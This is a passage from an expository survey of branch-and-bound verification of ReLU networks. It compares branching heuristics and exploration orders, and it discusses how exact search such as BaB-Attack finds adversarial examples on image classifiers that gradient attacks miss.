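A network with three ReLU layers has at most six candidates, so choosing which ReLU to split requires computing at most twelve fast bounds, however wide the layers are.

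The variant in step 1 replaces the minimum in the formula above with a maximum. De Palma and colleagues say this is meant to favour splits that help both new nodes, but working out the signs shows that it rewards the larger of the two gains. This probably does little harm, because step 4 compares splits by the worse of their two new nodes.

FSB was tested on three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks called Base, Wide and Deep. Compared with BaBSR, it sped up verification by about 35% on Base and by a factor of about ten on Deep. Verification using the new score without the tests in steps 3 and 4 was slower than BaBSR on Deep. This version chose ReLUs in earlier layers, so the program had to recompute more ranges after each split, and the tree did not shrink enough to make up for the extra time.

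### Rules learned from examples

Another way to approximate strong branching is to run it in advance and train a model to copy its choices. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Lu and Kumar, 2019) does this with a graph neural network, a model that takes a graph as its input. The graph is a copy of the network under test, with a node for each input and ReLU and an edge for each weight. Each node starts with facts such as its range, its bias and its value in the relaxation's solution. The model passes information forward and backward through the layers several times, then gives each ReLU a score.

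To produce training examples, they ran strong branching on selected candidates and measured the gain as

(min(L₁, 0) + min(L₂, 0) − 2L) / (−2L),

where L is the node's negative lower bound and L₁ and L₂ are the bounds after the split. The gain is 1 if both new nodes can be discarded and 0 if neither bound improves. In the example it is 1 for ReLU 3 and 0.5 for the others. The model learns to rank good splits above poor ones and does not have to predict the gain itself.

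After a poor split, the model is likely to make the same mistake in both new nodes, because they look much like the old one. Lu and Kumar therefore check the gain after each split and use a simple rule to choose instead if the gain is too small. An "online" version also uses these corrections to adjust the model during the search. The table shows the average number of branches on problems that every method solved.

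| Network and problems | BaBSR | Learned rule | Learned rule, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 579 | 286 | 253 |
| Base, medium | 1,405 | 583 | 502 |
| Base, hard | 2,494 | 995 | 814 |
| Wide | 843 | 387 | 354 |
| Deep | 417 | 209 | 199 |

The model was trained only on the Base network, so the results on Wide and Deep show that it transfers to larger networks of a similar kind. But the averages exclude the problems it failed to solve. Lu and Kumar had selected only Wide problems that BaBSR could solve within two hours, and the learned rule timed out on 12.7% of them. In later tests by De Palma and colleagues, FSB, which requires no training, was faster than the learned rule on average and needed fewer nodes.

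Swisa and Katz instead use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. The program first imitates existing rules in Marabou and then practises on its own. The penalty for each split is the number of splits in the resulting subtree divided by the largest number possible, which is 2^k − 1 when k ReLUs are still free. If 30 are free, a subtree of 1,000 splits gives a penalty of only about one in a million, so the program may learn little from its choices near the root. In the experiments, an existing rule made the first three levels of splits anyway.

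Swisa and Katz trained one model on safety properties of the collision-avoidance networks and another on robustness problems for one of those networks. Of the existing rules, Polarity had the lowest average time. It prefers ReLUs whose ranges are evenly balanced around zero. On 2,970 robustness problems with a one-hour limit, the learned rule reduced time-outs from 144 to 122 and the average time from 349 to 328 seconds. On the safety properties, it reduced the average time from 771 to 693 seconds. But the learned rule needed about 5% more iterations than Polarity in both tests, so the results do not show that it made the search smaller. Swisa and Katz leave transfer to other kinds of network for future work.

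### Counterexample-guided branching

The rules so far mostly judge a ReLU by its whole range. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, look instead at the input x* where the linear lower bound reaches its minimum. Unless x* is a real attack, the relaxation must be wrong there, and the rule looks for the ReLU most responsible. Its score is

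|g| · (height of the upper line at x* − real ReLU output at x*)

if g is negative, and zero if g is positive. In the second case the verifier can reduce the error by adjusting the slope α, without a split.

Li and colleagues illustrate the rule with two ReLUs of equal weight. The first has an input range from −2 to 18, and its input at x* is 8, so its error there is 1. The second has a range from −4 to 4 and an input of 0, so its error is 2. A rule that picks the widest range would split the first, even though the second has the larger error. The example is weaker evidence against BaBSR, whose error term is also larger for the second ReLU (2, compared with 1.8 for the first).

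The rule was added to α,β-CROWN and compared with BaBSR and FSB. Each entry gives the average number of branches and the average time.

| Network | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699; 9.8 s | 8; 7.1 s | 6; 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474; 40.7 s | 48,757; 29.4 s | 34,936; 26.1 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533; 25.2 s | 52,884; 30.9 s | 19,768; 19.6 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 911; 8.5 s | 996; 9.6 s | 651; 8.4 s |

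The new rule was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of the Wide problems, but a few very large trees made its average worse. On MNIST, most problems needed no splitting, so computing the score mainly added time. FSB had the fewest branches throughout and was slower only on Deep.

In the three-ReLU example, x* is the corner x₁ = x₂ = −1. ReLU 2 has an error of 1 there and the others have none, so the rule splits ReLU 2 and the proof takes five nodes instead of three. The score doesn't measure the benefit of splitting ReLU 3, which comes from narrowing the ranges of the other two. If the verifier keeps the root's ranges at every node, that benefit disappears, and starting with ReLU 3 takes seven nodes while starting with ReLU 2 still takes five. The best split therefore depends on how the verifier computes its bounds.

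### Splits that pay off only together

De Palma and colleagues found that keeping the root's ranges made their verifier faster on all three networks, even though the trees grew. In the example, keeping those ranges also exposes a weakness in all these rules. Whichever ReLU we split first, one new node has a bound of 0.5 and the other stays at −0.5, so even strong branching rates the three splits as equal. But splitting ReLUs 1 and 2 completes the proof, while splitting ReLU 3 and either of the others leaves a node at −0.5. We can't find this difference by scoring one split at a time. We could find it by testing every pair, but 100 unstable ReLUs form 4,950 pairs, each with up to four nodes to bound.

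*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests a small selection of such combinations. The program tries splitting each of 10 to 15 shortlisted ReLUs, uses a simpler rule to choose a second split in each new node, and scores the results. FSB also tests shortlisted ReLUs, but with only one level of splits. Because the tests take time, the program looks two levels ahead only near the top of the tree and then returns to the simpler rule.

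Marabou scores a split by how many ReLUs it stabilises in each of the two resulting nodes. If the counts are a and b, the score is ab/(a + b + 1), which for a given total is higher when the counts are closer. For example, counts of 5 and 5 give about 2.3, while 9 and 1 give about 0.8. The version for α,β-CROWN combines scores based on the ranges in a similar way.

How much the second split helps depends on the rule that picks it. In the example with the root's ranges, BaBSR would split ReLU 3 after ReLU 1, because ReLU 3 still scores 1.5 and ReLU 2 scores 1. The program would therefore never test the pair that completes the proof.

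The next table shows how many problems Marabou solved within 30 minutes, without and then with lookahead. Pseudo-impact is a rule in Marabou that tracks how much past splits on each ReLU have helped.

| Benchmark | Problems | BaBSR | Pseudo-impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties based on activation patterns | 235 | 30 → 47 | 19 → 24 |
| Networks used in computer systems | 120 | 80 → 80 | 82 → 94 |
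| MNIST, 20 layers of 20 ReLUs | 500 | 183 → 192 | 130 → 141 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 500 | 370 → 369 | 405 → 407 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 256 | 500 | 281 → 286 | 298 → 295 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 | 500 | 248 → 254 | 240 → 240 |

The largest gain, from 30 to 47 problems solved, shrank when Davis and colleagues changed the depth setting from 5 to 4 or 6. The number solved fell to 36, which suggests that some of the gain was luck. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved 619 of 1,072 image-classification problems and FSB solved 617. On problems that needed branch and bound to prove that no attack exists, lookahead was 15% to 24% faster on average.

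Lookahead takes a few seconds whether or not the problem is hard. In Marabou, it raised the solving time for one easy problem from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, almost all of it spent testing splits. On a hard problem, 7 seconds of testing helped cut the total from 538 seconds to 66.

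## Depth-first, best-first and other orders of exploration

Besides a branching rule for splitting nodes, the search needs a rule for choosing which open node to explore next. Every order leads to the same minimum, because the optimality proof does not depend on the order. The order does affect how soon the search finds a good incumbent, how many nodes it splits, and how many it has to keep in memory.

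### Three classic orders

Depth-first search always explores the most recently added open node next, so the open nodes form a stack. After each split, it explores one of the two new nodes and sets the other aside. When it can discard a node, it returns to the node it set aside most recently.

With k unstable ReLUs, depth-first search needs at most k splits to reach a node in which every ReLU is fixed, and the exact minimum there may improve the incumbent. Each split removes one node from the stack and adds two, so the stack never holds more than k + 1 nodes. For 100 unstable ReLUs that is 101 nodes, although the full tree has about 2^101. *Tree search algorithms for the Sequential Ordering Problem* gives the general rule that memory grows with the depth of the tree times the number of children per node.

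Breadth-first search takes the oldest open node, so it finishes each level of the tree before starting the next. Level 30 alone can hold more than a billion nodes, and the search reaches the fully fixed activation patterns last.

Best-first search takes the open node with the lowest lower bound. Its list of open nodes can also grow exponentially. If nodes on the same level have similar bounds and the bounds rise from one level to the next, best-first search works through the tree level by level, like breadth-first search. *Disjunctive Branch-and-Bound for Certifiably Optimal Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2023), which is about filling in the missing entries of a matrix, recommends best-first search until the open nodes no longer fit in memory, then depth-first search.

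*Branch and Bound in Mixed Integer Linear Programming Problems* (2021) describes two aims for the order of exploration, which are to find good solutions early and to raise the overall lower bound. Depth-first search selects nodes without regard to the second aim. The overall bound is the lowest bound among the open nodes, so splitting any other node does not change it. For a fixed branching rule, *Optimization Bounds from the Branching Dual* (2019) proves that exploring the node with the lowest bound first raises the overall bound as much as possible for a given amount of work. This is useful when a time limit will probably end the search before the lower and upper bounds meet.

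### The nodes that every order must split

Best-first search also comes close to the smallest possible number of splits when the goal is to find the exact minimum m*. The argument assumes that the branching rule's choice of ReLU at a given node does not depend on what the search has done elsewhere, and that a node's bound is never lower than its parent's. A verifier can enforce the second assumption by keeping the parent's bound whenever the new one is lower, since the parent's bound also holds for every input in the child node.

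Take any node whose lower bound L is below m*. No order can avoid splitting it:

- The incumbent is the margin of a real input, so it is never below m*. L is therefore always below the incumbent, and the search cannot discard the node for its bound.
- The relaxation has a solution, so the search cannot discard the node as infeasible.
- The node still has an unstable ReLU. Otherwise L would be the margin of a real input, and no real input has a margin below m*.
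- The node's ancestors have bounds no higher than L, so the same argument applies to them, and the search must eventually reach the node.

Best-first search never splits a node whose bound exceeds the optimal value m*. Until the incumbent equals m*, some open node contains a worst-case input, and that node's bound is at most m*. Best-first search picks the open node with the lowest bound, so that bound is also at most m*. Once the incumbent equals m*, the search discards every node with a higher bound.

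*A Theoretical and Computational Analysis of Full Strong-Branching* (2021) shows that best-first search also never splits nodes whose bound is exactly m*, provided that the solver returns a real solution whenever one is among the relaxation's minimisers. In a network, such a solution is an input whose true margin equals the bound. If the node contains a worst-case input, the solver finds one while bounding the node, and the incumbent drops to m*. Otherwise, another node contains one, and the search finds it there first. A solver that returns a different minimiser may cause some extra splits.

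The first assumption fails for several of the methods described earlier. Marabou's pseudo-impact rule learns from past splits, and clauses and cuts carry information from one branch to another. With these methods, a different order can produce a different tree, and best-first search loses its guarantee.

### When the order makes a difference

If the search only has to decide whether an attack exists, and none does, every order explores the same tree. The search discards a node when its bound is above zero, and this test never changes because no incumbent ever falls below zero. Whether the search splits a node therefore depends only on that node. In the version of the three-ReLU network with the constant 3.5, the proof takes three nodes in any order.

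If an attack exists, the search can stop as soon as it finds one, and with a lucky order it may explore only a tiny part of the tree. The guarantee for best-first search does not apply here, because it concerns the number of splits needed to prove the minimum, and one successful attack makes that proof unnecessary.

A search for the exact minimum m* must prove that no lower value exists. If the incumbent, the lowest value found so far, is too high, the search may also split nodes that a lower incumbent would discard. If the incumbent equals m* from the start, every order splits exactly the nodes with bounds below m*. Depth-first search then needs no more splits than best-first search and uses far less memory.

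### The three-ReLU network, depth-first

The original three-ReLU network, with the constant 2.5, shows how a poor incumbent can hurt the search. Suppose depth-first search starts with an incumbent of 0.5, the value most PGD runs reach, and updates it only at nodes that the relaxation solves exactly, as in the optimiser of Strong and colleagues. Under the loop's ordinary rule, the candidate at the root would immediately lower the incumbent to −0.5, and the order of exploration would not matter.

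The search needs 7 nodes in total if it first enters the node where ReLU 3 is on, because it finds the margin −0.5 there and can later discard the node where ReLU 3 is off. It needs 11 if it enters the "off" node first.

| Node | Fixed ReLUs | Lower bound | Incumbent afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | −1.5 | 0.5 | split ReLU 3 |
| 2 | 3 off | −0.357 | 0.5 | split ReLU 1 |
| 3 | 3 off, 1 on | −0.357 | 0.5 | split ReLU 2 |
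| 4 | 3 off, 1 on, 2 on | 0.5 | 0.5 | discard |
| 5 | 3 off, 1 on, 2 off | 0.5 | 0.5 | discard |
| 6 | 3 off, 1 off | 0.5 | 0.5 | discard |
| 7 | 3 on | −0.9 | 0.5 | split ReLU 1 |
| 8 | 3 on, 1 on | −0.5 | −0.5 | discard |
| 9 | 3 on, 1 off | −0.9 | −0.5 | split ReLU 2 |
| 10 | 3 on, 1 off, 2 on | −0.5 | −0.5 | discard |
| 11 | 3 on, 1 off, 2 off | −0.5 | −0.5 | discard |

Nodes 3 to 6 are wasted, because the search finds the margin −0.5 only at node 8.

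Best-first search uses 7 nodes whichever side it creates first. It splits the root and the two nodes with bounds of −0.9, which are the only three nodes with bounds below m* = −0.5. Breadth-first search uses 7 nodes if it starts with ReLU 3 on and 9 if it starts with ReLU 3 off.

If depth-first search takes the wrong branch near the root, it can therefore have to explore a whole subtree before trying the other branch. Here that subtree had four nodes, but with 20 ReLUs still free it could have about two million. *Tree search algorithms for the Sequential Ordering Problem* (2019) says it is virtually impossible for depth-first search to recover from a bad decision at the root of a large tree, and mentions random restarts as one remedy.

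A good starting attack limits the number of extra nodes the search explores when it takes the worse direction. With any incumbent of −0.357 or lower, the search would have discarded node 2 at once and taken 7 nodes in either direction. PGD reaches −0.5 from starting points in a quarter of the square, so the probability that ten random starts all miss it is only about 6%.

### Fewer nodes do not always mean less time

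Many mixed-integer solvers combine depth-first and best-first search even when they have plenty of memory. Borst, Dadush and colleagues (2022), in *A nearly optimal randomized algorithm for explorable heap selection*, cite experiments in which depth-first search was often faster. They explain that depth-first search usually moves to a node much like the last one, so the linear-programming solver can start from its previous solution. Best-first search may jump to a distant part of the tree, where the solver has to undo many changes to the variables' ranges and make others.

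Borst and colleagues model the effort of moving between nodes as the distance travelled along the edges of the tree. If the lowest bounds alternate between two long branches, best-first search goes back through the root at every step. It then travels a distance proportional to n² to visit n nodes, even though n is the smallest possible number of nodes. Depth-first search avoids this repeated travel, but its running time can be arbitrarily long if it explores the wrong branch first.

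A compromise is to run depth-first search with a cutoff and turn back wherever a bound exceeds it. With the right cutoff, the search visits only the necessary nodes and stores very little, but that cutoff is hard to find. Karp, Saks and Wigderson proposed a search of this kind in 1986, and Borst and colleagues found a faster one that explores random branches to narrow down the cutoff. The expected distance it travels through the tree is at most proportional to n(log n)³, and its memory use is proportional to log n.

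These savings probably matter less for a verifier that runs on a GPU, because the nodes in a batch can be far apart in the tree.

### ABONN and Oliva

Two verifiers from 2025 change the order to find attacks sooner. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, present ABONN, which gives every undecided node a score for how likely it is to contain an attack:

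λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · L/L_min.

K is the number of ReLUs in the network, L is the node's negative lower bound, and L_min is the most negative bound, which scales the second term to at most 1. The idea behind the first term is that the relaxation is tighter deep in the tree, so a negative bound there is more likely to reflect a real attack. The default value of λ is 0.5.

ABONN uses these scores in a Monte Carlo tree search, a method that favours promising branches but still spends some effort on the others. Each round works as follows:

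1. Start at the root and move down to an unsplit node. At each step, choose the child with the higher value of R + c·√(2 ln N / n), where R is the best score in the child's subtree, n is the number of nodes in that subtree, N is the number in the parent's subtree, and c is 0.2.
2. Split the node reached, bound both new nodes, and compute their scores. A node proved safe gets −∞, and a node with a real attack gets +∞.
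3. Update R for every node on the path back to the root.

The square root favours less-explored branches. If a parent's subtree has 21 nodes, with 15 under one child and 5 under the other, the smaller branch gets an advantage of about 0.09, so the search chooses it unless its best score is lower than the other branch's by more than that.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* uses the same score in a verifier called Oliva, which has two versions. The greedy version always splits the node with the highest score. The other borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts many poor moves at first and fewer later. At each fork, with probability exp(−gap/T), it picks either child with equal chance, where gap is the difference between their scores. Otherwise it takes the better child. The temperature T starts at 1 and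 falls by 1% each round. For a gap of 0.1, the search takes the worse child about 45% of the time at first and about 7% after 300 rounds.

The greedy order is almost the same as best-first search. K is the total number of ReLUs in the network, so the depth term is tiny and the bound determines nearly every choice. In a network with 3,172 ReLUs and λ = 0.5, being 30 levels deeper raises the score only as much as lowering the bound by about 1% of L_min.

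ABONN and Oliva were each tested against a breadth-first baseline that used the same bounds and branching rule, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. ABONN's 552 problems came from two MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks. On CIFAR-10 it solved 248 of 336 problems, compared with 76 for the baseline, and was up to 24.7 times faster. On MNIST it solved 149 of 216, slightly fewer than the baseline's 154. Results on Oliva's 690 problems were similar.

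| Network | Problems | Breadth-first | Greedy | Annealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 100 | 96 | 95 | 99 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 256 | 78 | 65 | 67 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 173 | 42 | 154 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 143 | 33 | 92 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 196 | 40 | 131 | 112 |

Oliva's largest speed-ups were about 25 times on MNIST and 80 times on CIFAR-10, but the median was about 2.2. On one MNIST problem, the greedy version was about 50 times slower than the baseline. Breadth-first search is also a weak baseline for finding attacks, since it reaches deep nodes last. With λ set to 0, the score depends only on the bound, so the greedy version becomes ordinary best-first search. On 25 problems for the Wide network, the average speed-up over breadth-first search was between 3.4 and 4.7 for every λ tested from 0 to 1, and was highest at 0.5. So best-first search alone gives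 most of the gain on these problems, and the depth term adds a smaller amount.

Because the annealed version makes random choices, running it again can give a different result. On 34 attackable problems, repeated runs found several attacks that ABONN missed. In one case, ABONN still had no attack after running past the time limit. In single runs, however, the greedy version solved 40 problems that the annealed version did not, compared with only 11 the other way round.

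### Attackable and robust inputs

If the order of exploration only helps to find attacks, it should give no speed-up on robust inputs. Oliva's results are largely consistent with this. The greedy version had a median speed-up of about 2.5 on the Base network and 3 on Deep for attackable problems, but both versions took about as long as breadth-first search on robust ones.

ABONN's results on the smaller MNIST network agree. On Deep, however, ABONN was also faster on robust inputs, which Fukuda and colleagues call surprising. They suspect that the new order led the branching rule to choose better ReLUs to split. That could happen only if the rule's choice at a node depended on earlier steps of the search, since otherwise every order would end with the same tree. They leave the question to future work.

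An order that finds attacks sooner also helps a verifier less if the verifier runs PGD first. In Davis and Wu's α,β-CROWN tests, for example, PGD left no attacks for the search to find. Reordering can help find the attacks that PGD misses, which is also the purpose of BaB-Attack, Zhang and colleagues' attack program.

### Skipping nodes along a path

On a robust input, a faster proof has to come from bounding fewer nodes. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (July 2026) does this with a program called BMiner. Along a path from the root, the lower bound usually rises with each split until it becomes positive, and the first node with a positive bound is the path's verdict boundary. The standard loop, whether depth-first or breadth-first, bounds every node down to the boundary, while BMiner tries to jump straight to it.

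One version uses exponential search. It bounds the nodes 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 splits further down, and so on, until a bound is positive. It then runs a binary search between the last two depths. If the first positive bound is 13 splits down, the jumps end at 16 and the binary search tests 12, 14 and 13. The search bounds 9 nodes in total, instead of the 14 it would bound by checking every depth in order.

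The other version estimates the boundary from how fast the bound rises. If the bound is −2 at the root and −1.5 after five splits, it has risen by 0.1 per split and should reach zero 20 splits below the root. The program tests that depth, corrects the estimate, and finishes by bisection.

If the boundary comes after 13 splits, the node proved safe there covers only one of the two modes of each ReLU that was split. BMiner therefore adds 13 nodes to its list, one for each split on the path. Each puts that split's ReLU in the opposite mode and keeps the earlier choices. Together with the safe node, they cover every activation pattern.

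The method has two weaknesses. The program has to choose several ReLUs at once from a single set of scores, because it does not bound the nodes in between. The bound can also fall after a split, because α,β-CROWN adjusts its slopes again at each node. The bound never fell on 72% of paths in the four-layer MNIST network, and on at least 97% of paths in each of the other four networks. A fall can waste time but cannot make a proof wrong, because any positive lower bound is valid.

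On 500 problems, the second version took 17% to 29% less time on average than α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. The first version took only about 4% less on most networks. The gains came mainly from long paths. In the worst case, the second version was 16.7% slower because it overshot the boundary and had to go back. The next table gives the totals for all five networks.

| Verifier | Proved safe | Attacks found | Unsolved |
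|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 | 129 |
| Oliva | 284 | 44 | 172 |
| BMiner, exponential search | 366 | 8 | 126 |
| BMiner, estimated boundary | 373 | 12 | 115 |

Oliva found by far the most attacks but proved the fewest inputs safe. It solved 328 problems in total, fewer than α,β-CROWN's 371, whereas in Oliva's own tests the greedy version solved 539 and α,β-CROWN 307. The two studies used the same kinds of network but different problems and machines, so the ranking of whole verifiers depends on the test. The comparison between Oliva and its breadth-first baseline is better evidence about exploration order, because both use the same bounds and branching rule.

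### GeoCert: from one linear region to the next

The orders above all explore a tree of partly fixed patterns. GeoCert, the algorithm introduced in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019), instead walks through the linear regions themselves. It starts from the region that contains the original input and finds the distance to the nearest successful attack. It relies on the fact that two regions that share a face normally differ in the mode of just one ReLU.

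GeoCert keeps a list of faces, sorted by distance from the original input, and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the distance to each face of the first region and add the faces to the list. A part of the decision boundary, where a rival's score equals the true class's score, also counts as a face.
2. Take the nearest face off the list.
3. If it belongs to the decision boundary, stop and return its distance.
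4. Otherwise, enter the region on the other side, add its faces, and go back to step 2.

In the one-input toy network, the first region runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and both of its faces are 0.5 away. The margin would reach zero at −1.5 beyond the left face, and it reaches zero at 5/6 beyond the right face. The nearest face remaining on the list is now the decision boundary at 5/6, which is the threshold found earlier by hand.

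The first boundary face GeoCert takes off its list is always the one nearest the original input. A straight line from the input to the nearest boundary point crosses only faces at least as close as that point, so GeoCert opens the regions along the line before it can accept a more distant boundary. Each distance it takes off the list is also a proven lower bound on the threshold, so the search still provides a useful bound if it runs out of time.

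GeoCert's drawback is that it must examine every region that touches the ball centred on the input and reaching to the nearest adversarial example, while a tree search can discard a huge number of regions with one bound. Jordan and colleagues reduce the work by adding a second term to the distance. This term, the margin at a point divided by the fastest rate at which the margin can change, is a lower bound on the remaining distance to the decision boundary, so the search avoids directions in which the margin is large.

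In a comparison on 128 images of the digits 1 and 7, GeoCert and a mixed-integer program found the same exact distances under the maximum norm. On a network with 70 ReLUs, GeoCert took 1.3 seconds on average and the mixed-integer program took 0.9. On a network with 40 ReLUs, they took 4.0 and 0.7 seconds. On a 60-ReLU network that neither method could finish in five minutes, GeoCert proved larger safe distances on every image tested. Part of that advantage came from the set-up, because the mixed-integer program tested only the distances 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on. On one image, for example, it proved a safe distance of 2 and GeoCert proved 2.25.

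*Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) combines this walk with a tree. Its method, LayerCert, first considers only the regions formed by the first layer's ReLUs, then divides the nearest of these by the second layer, and so on. LayerCert still reaches the complete regions in order of distance, but it can discard a first-layer region and everything inside it if a quick bound shows that the region contains no decision boundary. On a network with three layers of 20 ReLUs, GeoCert solved an average of 3,298 optimisation problems per image and took 212 seconds. The extra distance term reduced this to 1,055 problems and 90 seconds, and LayerCert with its quick bounds needed 613 problems and 23 seconds. With three layers of 50 ReLUs, every version exceeded the half-hour limit on at least one image.

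## What exact search finds beyond gradient attacks, and how far its answers can be trusted

A search must cover the whole tree to prove that a network is safe, but a single input with a negative margin is enough to show that it isn't. BaB-Attack, by Zhang and colleagues, looks for such an input without trying to prove safety. Verifiers usually explore the node with the lowest bound first, which tends to produce a wide, shallow tree, while BaB-Attack tries to go deep quickly. It also reuses the inputs that came closest to succeeding in attacks that need less computation.

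### How BaB-Attack searches

The program first runs PGD from many varied starting points and keeps a pool of the inputs with the smallest margins, each with a different activation pattern. All these margins are still positive, so none of the inputs is an attack.

Two searches then run in parallel. The first is a beam search, which moves down the tree on a graphics processor but keeps only a limited number of nodes at each stage:

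1. Split eight ReLUs below each current node, which gives 2⁸ = 256 new nodes.
2. Compute a lower bound L for each new node with α,β-CROWN, and discard those with a positive bound.
3. Draw a fixed number of the others at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−0.1·L).
4. Repeat from the nodes drawn.

A node's lower bound has only a mild effect on its chance of being drawn. A node with a bound of −10 is about 2.5 times as likely to be drawn first as one with a bound of −1.

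Before the beam reaches the bottom of the tree, the program passes the most promising nodes to a mixed-integer solver. Many ReLUs may still be free at that point, so the program also fixes every ReLU that is in the same mode for all the near-successes in the pool. This step, called diving, relies on the guess that a real attack will share those modes.

The second search runs on CPUs and starts from the bottom of the tree. It takes one input from a pool of near-successful ones, frees the ReLUs whose modes differ across the pool, and keeps the others in that input's modes. A mixed-integer solver then looks for the smallest margin over the freed ReLUs. If the input it finds is still not an attack, that input joins the pool and can become the next starting point.

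Suppose a network has four ReLUs and the pool holds three inputs with the patterns 1101, 1001 and 1011, where 1 means on and 0 means off. All three have the first and last ReLUs on, so the solver fixes those two and searches the four remaining patterns instead of all sixteen. One of the four is 1111, which no input in the pool has. PGD might reach inputs with that pattern only by crossing inputs with a higher margin, which its steps avoid, but the solver searches the pattern directly.

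Diving and local search both have an adjustable threshold for agreement. The experiments appear to set both thresholds to unanimity. If so, the two methods fix the same ReLUs, and diving adds only the splits from the beam search.

The beam search never returns to the nodes it did not draw, and one of them may contain the only attack, so a failed run does not prove that no attack exists. Backtracking would restore completeness, but Zhang and colleagues expect that visiting every node would often take an infeasible amount of time and memory.

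### Images that strong gradient attacks could not break

Zhang and colleagues tested the program on images that strong attacks could not break and α,β-CROWN could not prove safe, including the 616 MNIST images mentioned earlier. The strong attacks included PGD with 500 restarts and AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks that need no tuning.

BaB-Attack was compared with a mixed-integer solver. Both methods had up to an hour per image and eight processor cores, and BaB-Attack also had a graphics processor. The solver received tight ranges from α-CROWN, which made it much stronger than the original program of Tjeng and colleagues. The last two columns give the number of images broken and the average time.

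| Classifier | ε | Undecided images | Mixed-integer solver | BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 47 | 20; 66 s | 20; 36 s |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 616 | 20; 2,210 s | 32; 167 s |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 151 | 3; 989 s | 3; 55 s |
| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 265 | 1; 867 s | 1; 96 s |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 914 | 3; 1,852 s | 6; 108 s |
| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 1,207 | 9; 938 s | 26; 66 s |

BaB-Attack never found fewer attacks than the solver, and it found clearly more on B and F. Each method's average time excludes images on which it timed out, so the two averages in a row can cover different images, and their ratio is only a rough measure of relative speed.

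In total, BaB-Attack broke 88 of the 3,200 images, or fewer than 3%, and the solver broke 56. BaB-Attack left 584 images unbroken on model B and 1,181 on model F. Some of these may be safe, and others may have attacks that nobody has found. For model A, a later table in the paper lists only 20 images instead of 47. The solver may have proved the other 27 safe, but Zhang and colleagues do not say so.

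They also tried six other attacks on the same images. The best was Square, a random search that uses no gradients, which broke seven images. The other five together broke at most four. These attacks took 12 seconds or less per image on average, far less time than BaB-Attack had. But the images had already withstood hundreds of PGD restarts, and more restarts would probably have added little.

To find out which parts of BaB-Attack matter, Zhang and colleagues ran it on models A and B with some of them switched off.

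| Version | Broken on A (of 20) | Broken on B (of 616) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search with random choices | 8 | 4 |
| Beam search guided by lower bounds | 16 | 6 |
| Guided, with diving | 16 | 10 |
| Guided, with local search | 20 | 31 |
| Guided, with both | 20 | 32 |

Lower bounds doubled the number of successes on A but added only two on B. Local search made the largest difference on B, raising the count from 6 to 31. Many of the missed attacks therefore seem to lie near inputs PGD had already found, meaning that most of their ReLUs have the same modes. Every version included the beam search, so the test does not measure how well local search would do alone.

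### How close heuristic attacks usually come

Gradient attacks do better in direct comparisons with exact answers than these results might suggest. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) measured the distance from an image to the nearest successful attack. They used about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and nine small networks per dataset (three architectures, each trained in three ways). They ran seven heuristics, including PGD and plain random noise, and kept the closest attack that any of them found. They then computed the exact distance with Tjeng and colleagues' MIPVerify.

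The heuristic distance was on average 4.1% too large on MNIST and 2.2% too large on CIFAR-10. For 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR-10 images, the error was smaller than 1/255, the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can store. A straight line predicted the exact distance from the heuristic one almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99. An attack with such regular errors is still useful, because one can correct its answer.

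With faster settings, the heuristics did about as well and took around 8 hours on one desktop computer. The whole experiment with the exact solver and the slower settings used about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster.

Tjeng and colleagues compared attack success rates at a fixed ε instead of comparing distances. On their digit classifier with an average of 121 unstable ReLUs, PGD raised the error to 4.11% at ε = 0.1, while exact search showed that the true figure was 4.38%. PGD had therefore missed attacks on 27 of the 10,000 test images.

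More recent evidence points the same way but is less conclusive. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ordinary PGD typically comes within 1% of the robust accuracy measured by a much slower set of attacks. The comparison includes no exact results, so it cannot reveal adversarial perturbations that both methods miss.

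### Why both findings can hold

A small error in distance changes the answer to whether an attack exists at a fixed ε only when the true distance is near ε. Suppose a heuristic always overestimates the distance by 4.1% and we ask whether an attack exists at ε = 0.1. It gives the wrong answer only if the nearest attack lies between about 0.096 and 0.1. A heuristic can therefore miss attacks on some images at a fixed ε even though its distances are close to exact on average.

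The two studies also chose their images in nearly opposite ways. Marro and Lombardi left out cases where MIPVerify could not prove its distance optimal, about 12% of the total on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues kept only images that a leading verifier could not settle. If images that are hard to verify are also hard to attack, the first study understates the errors of gradient attacks and the second greatly overstates how often they fail. Marro and Lombardi's networks were also smaller, with at most about 80,000 parameters compared with about 166,000 in model B.

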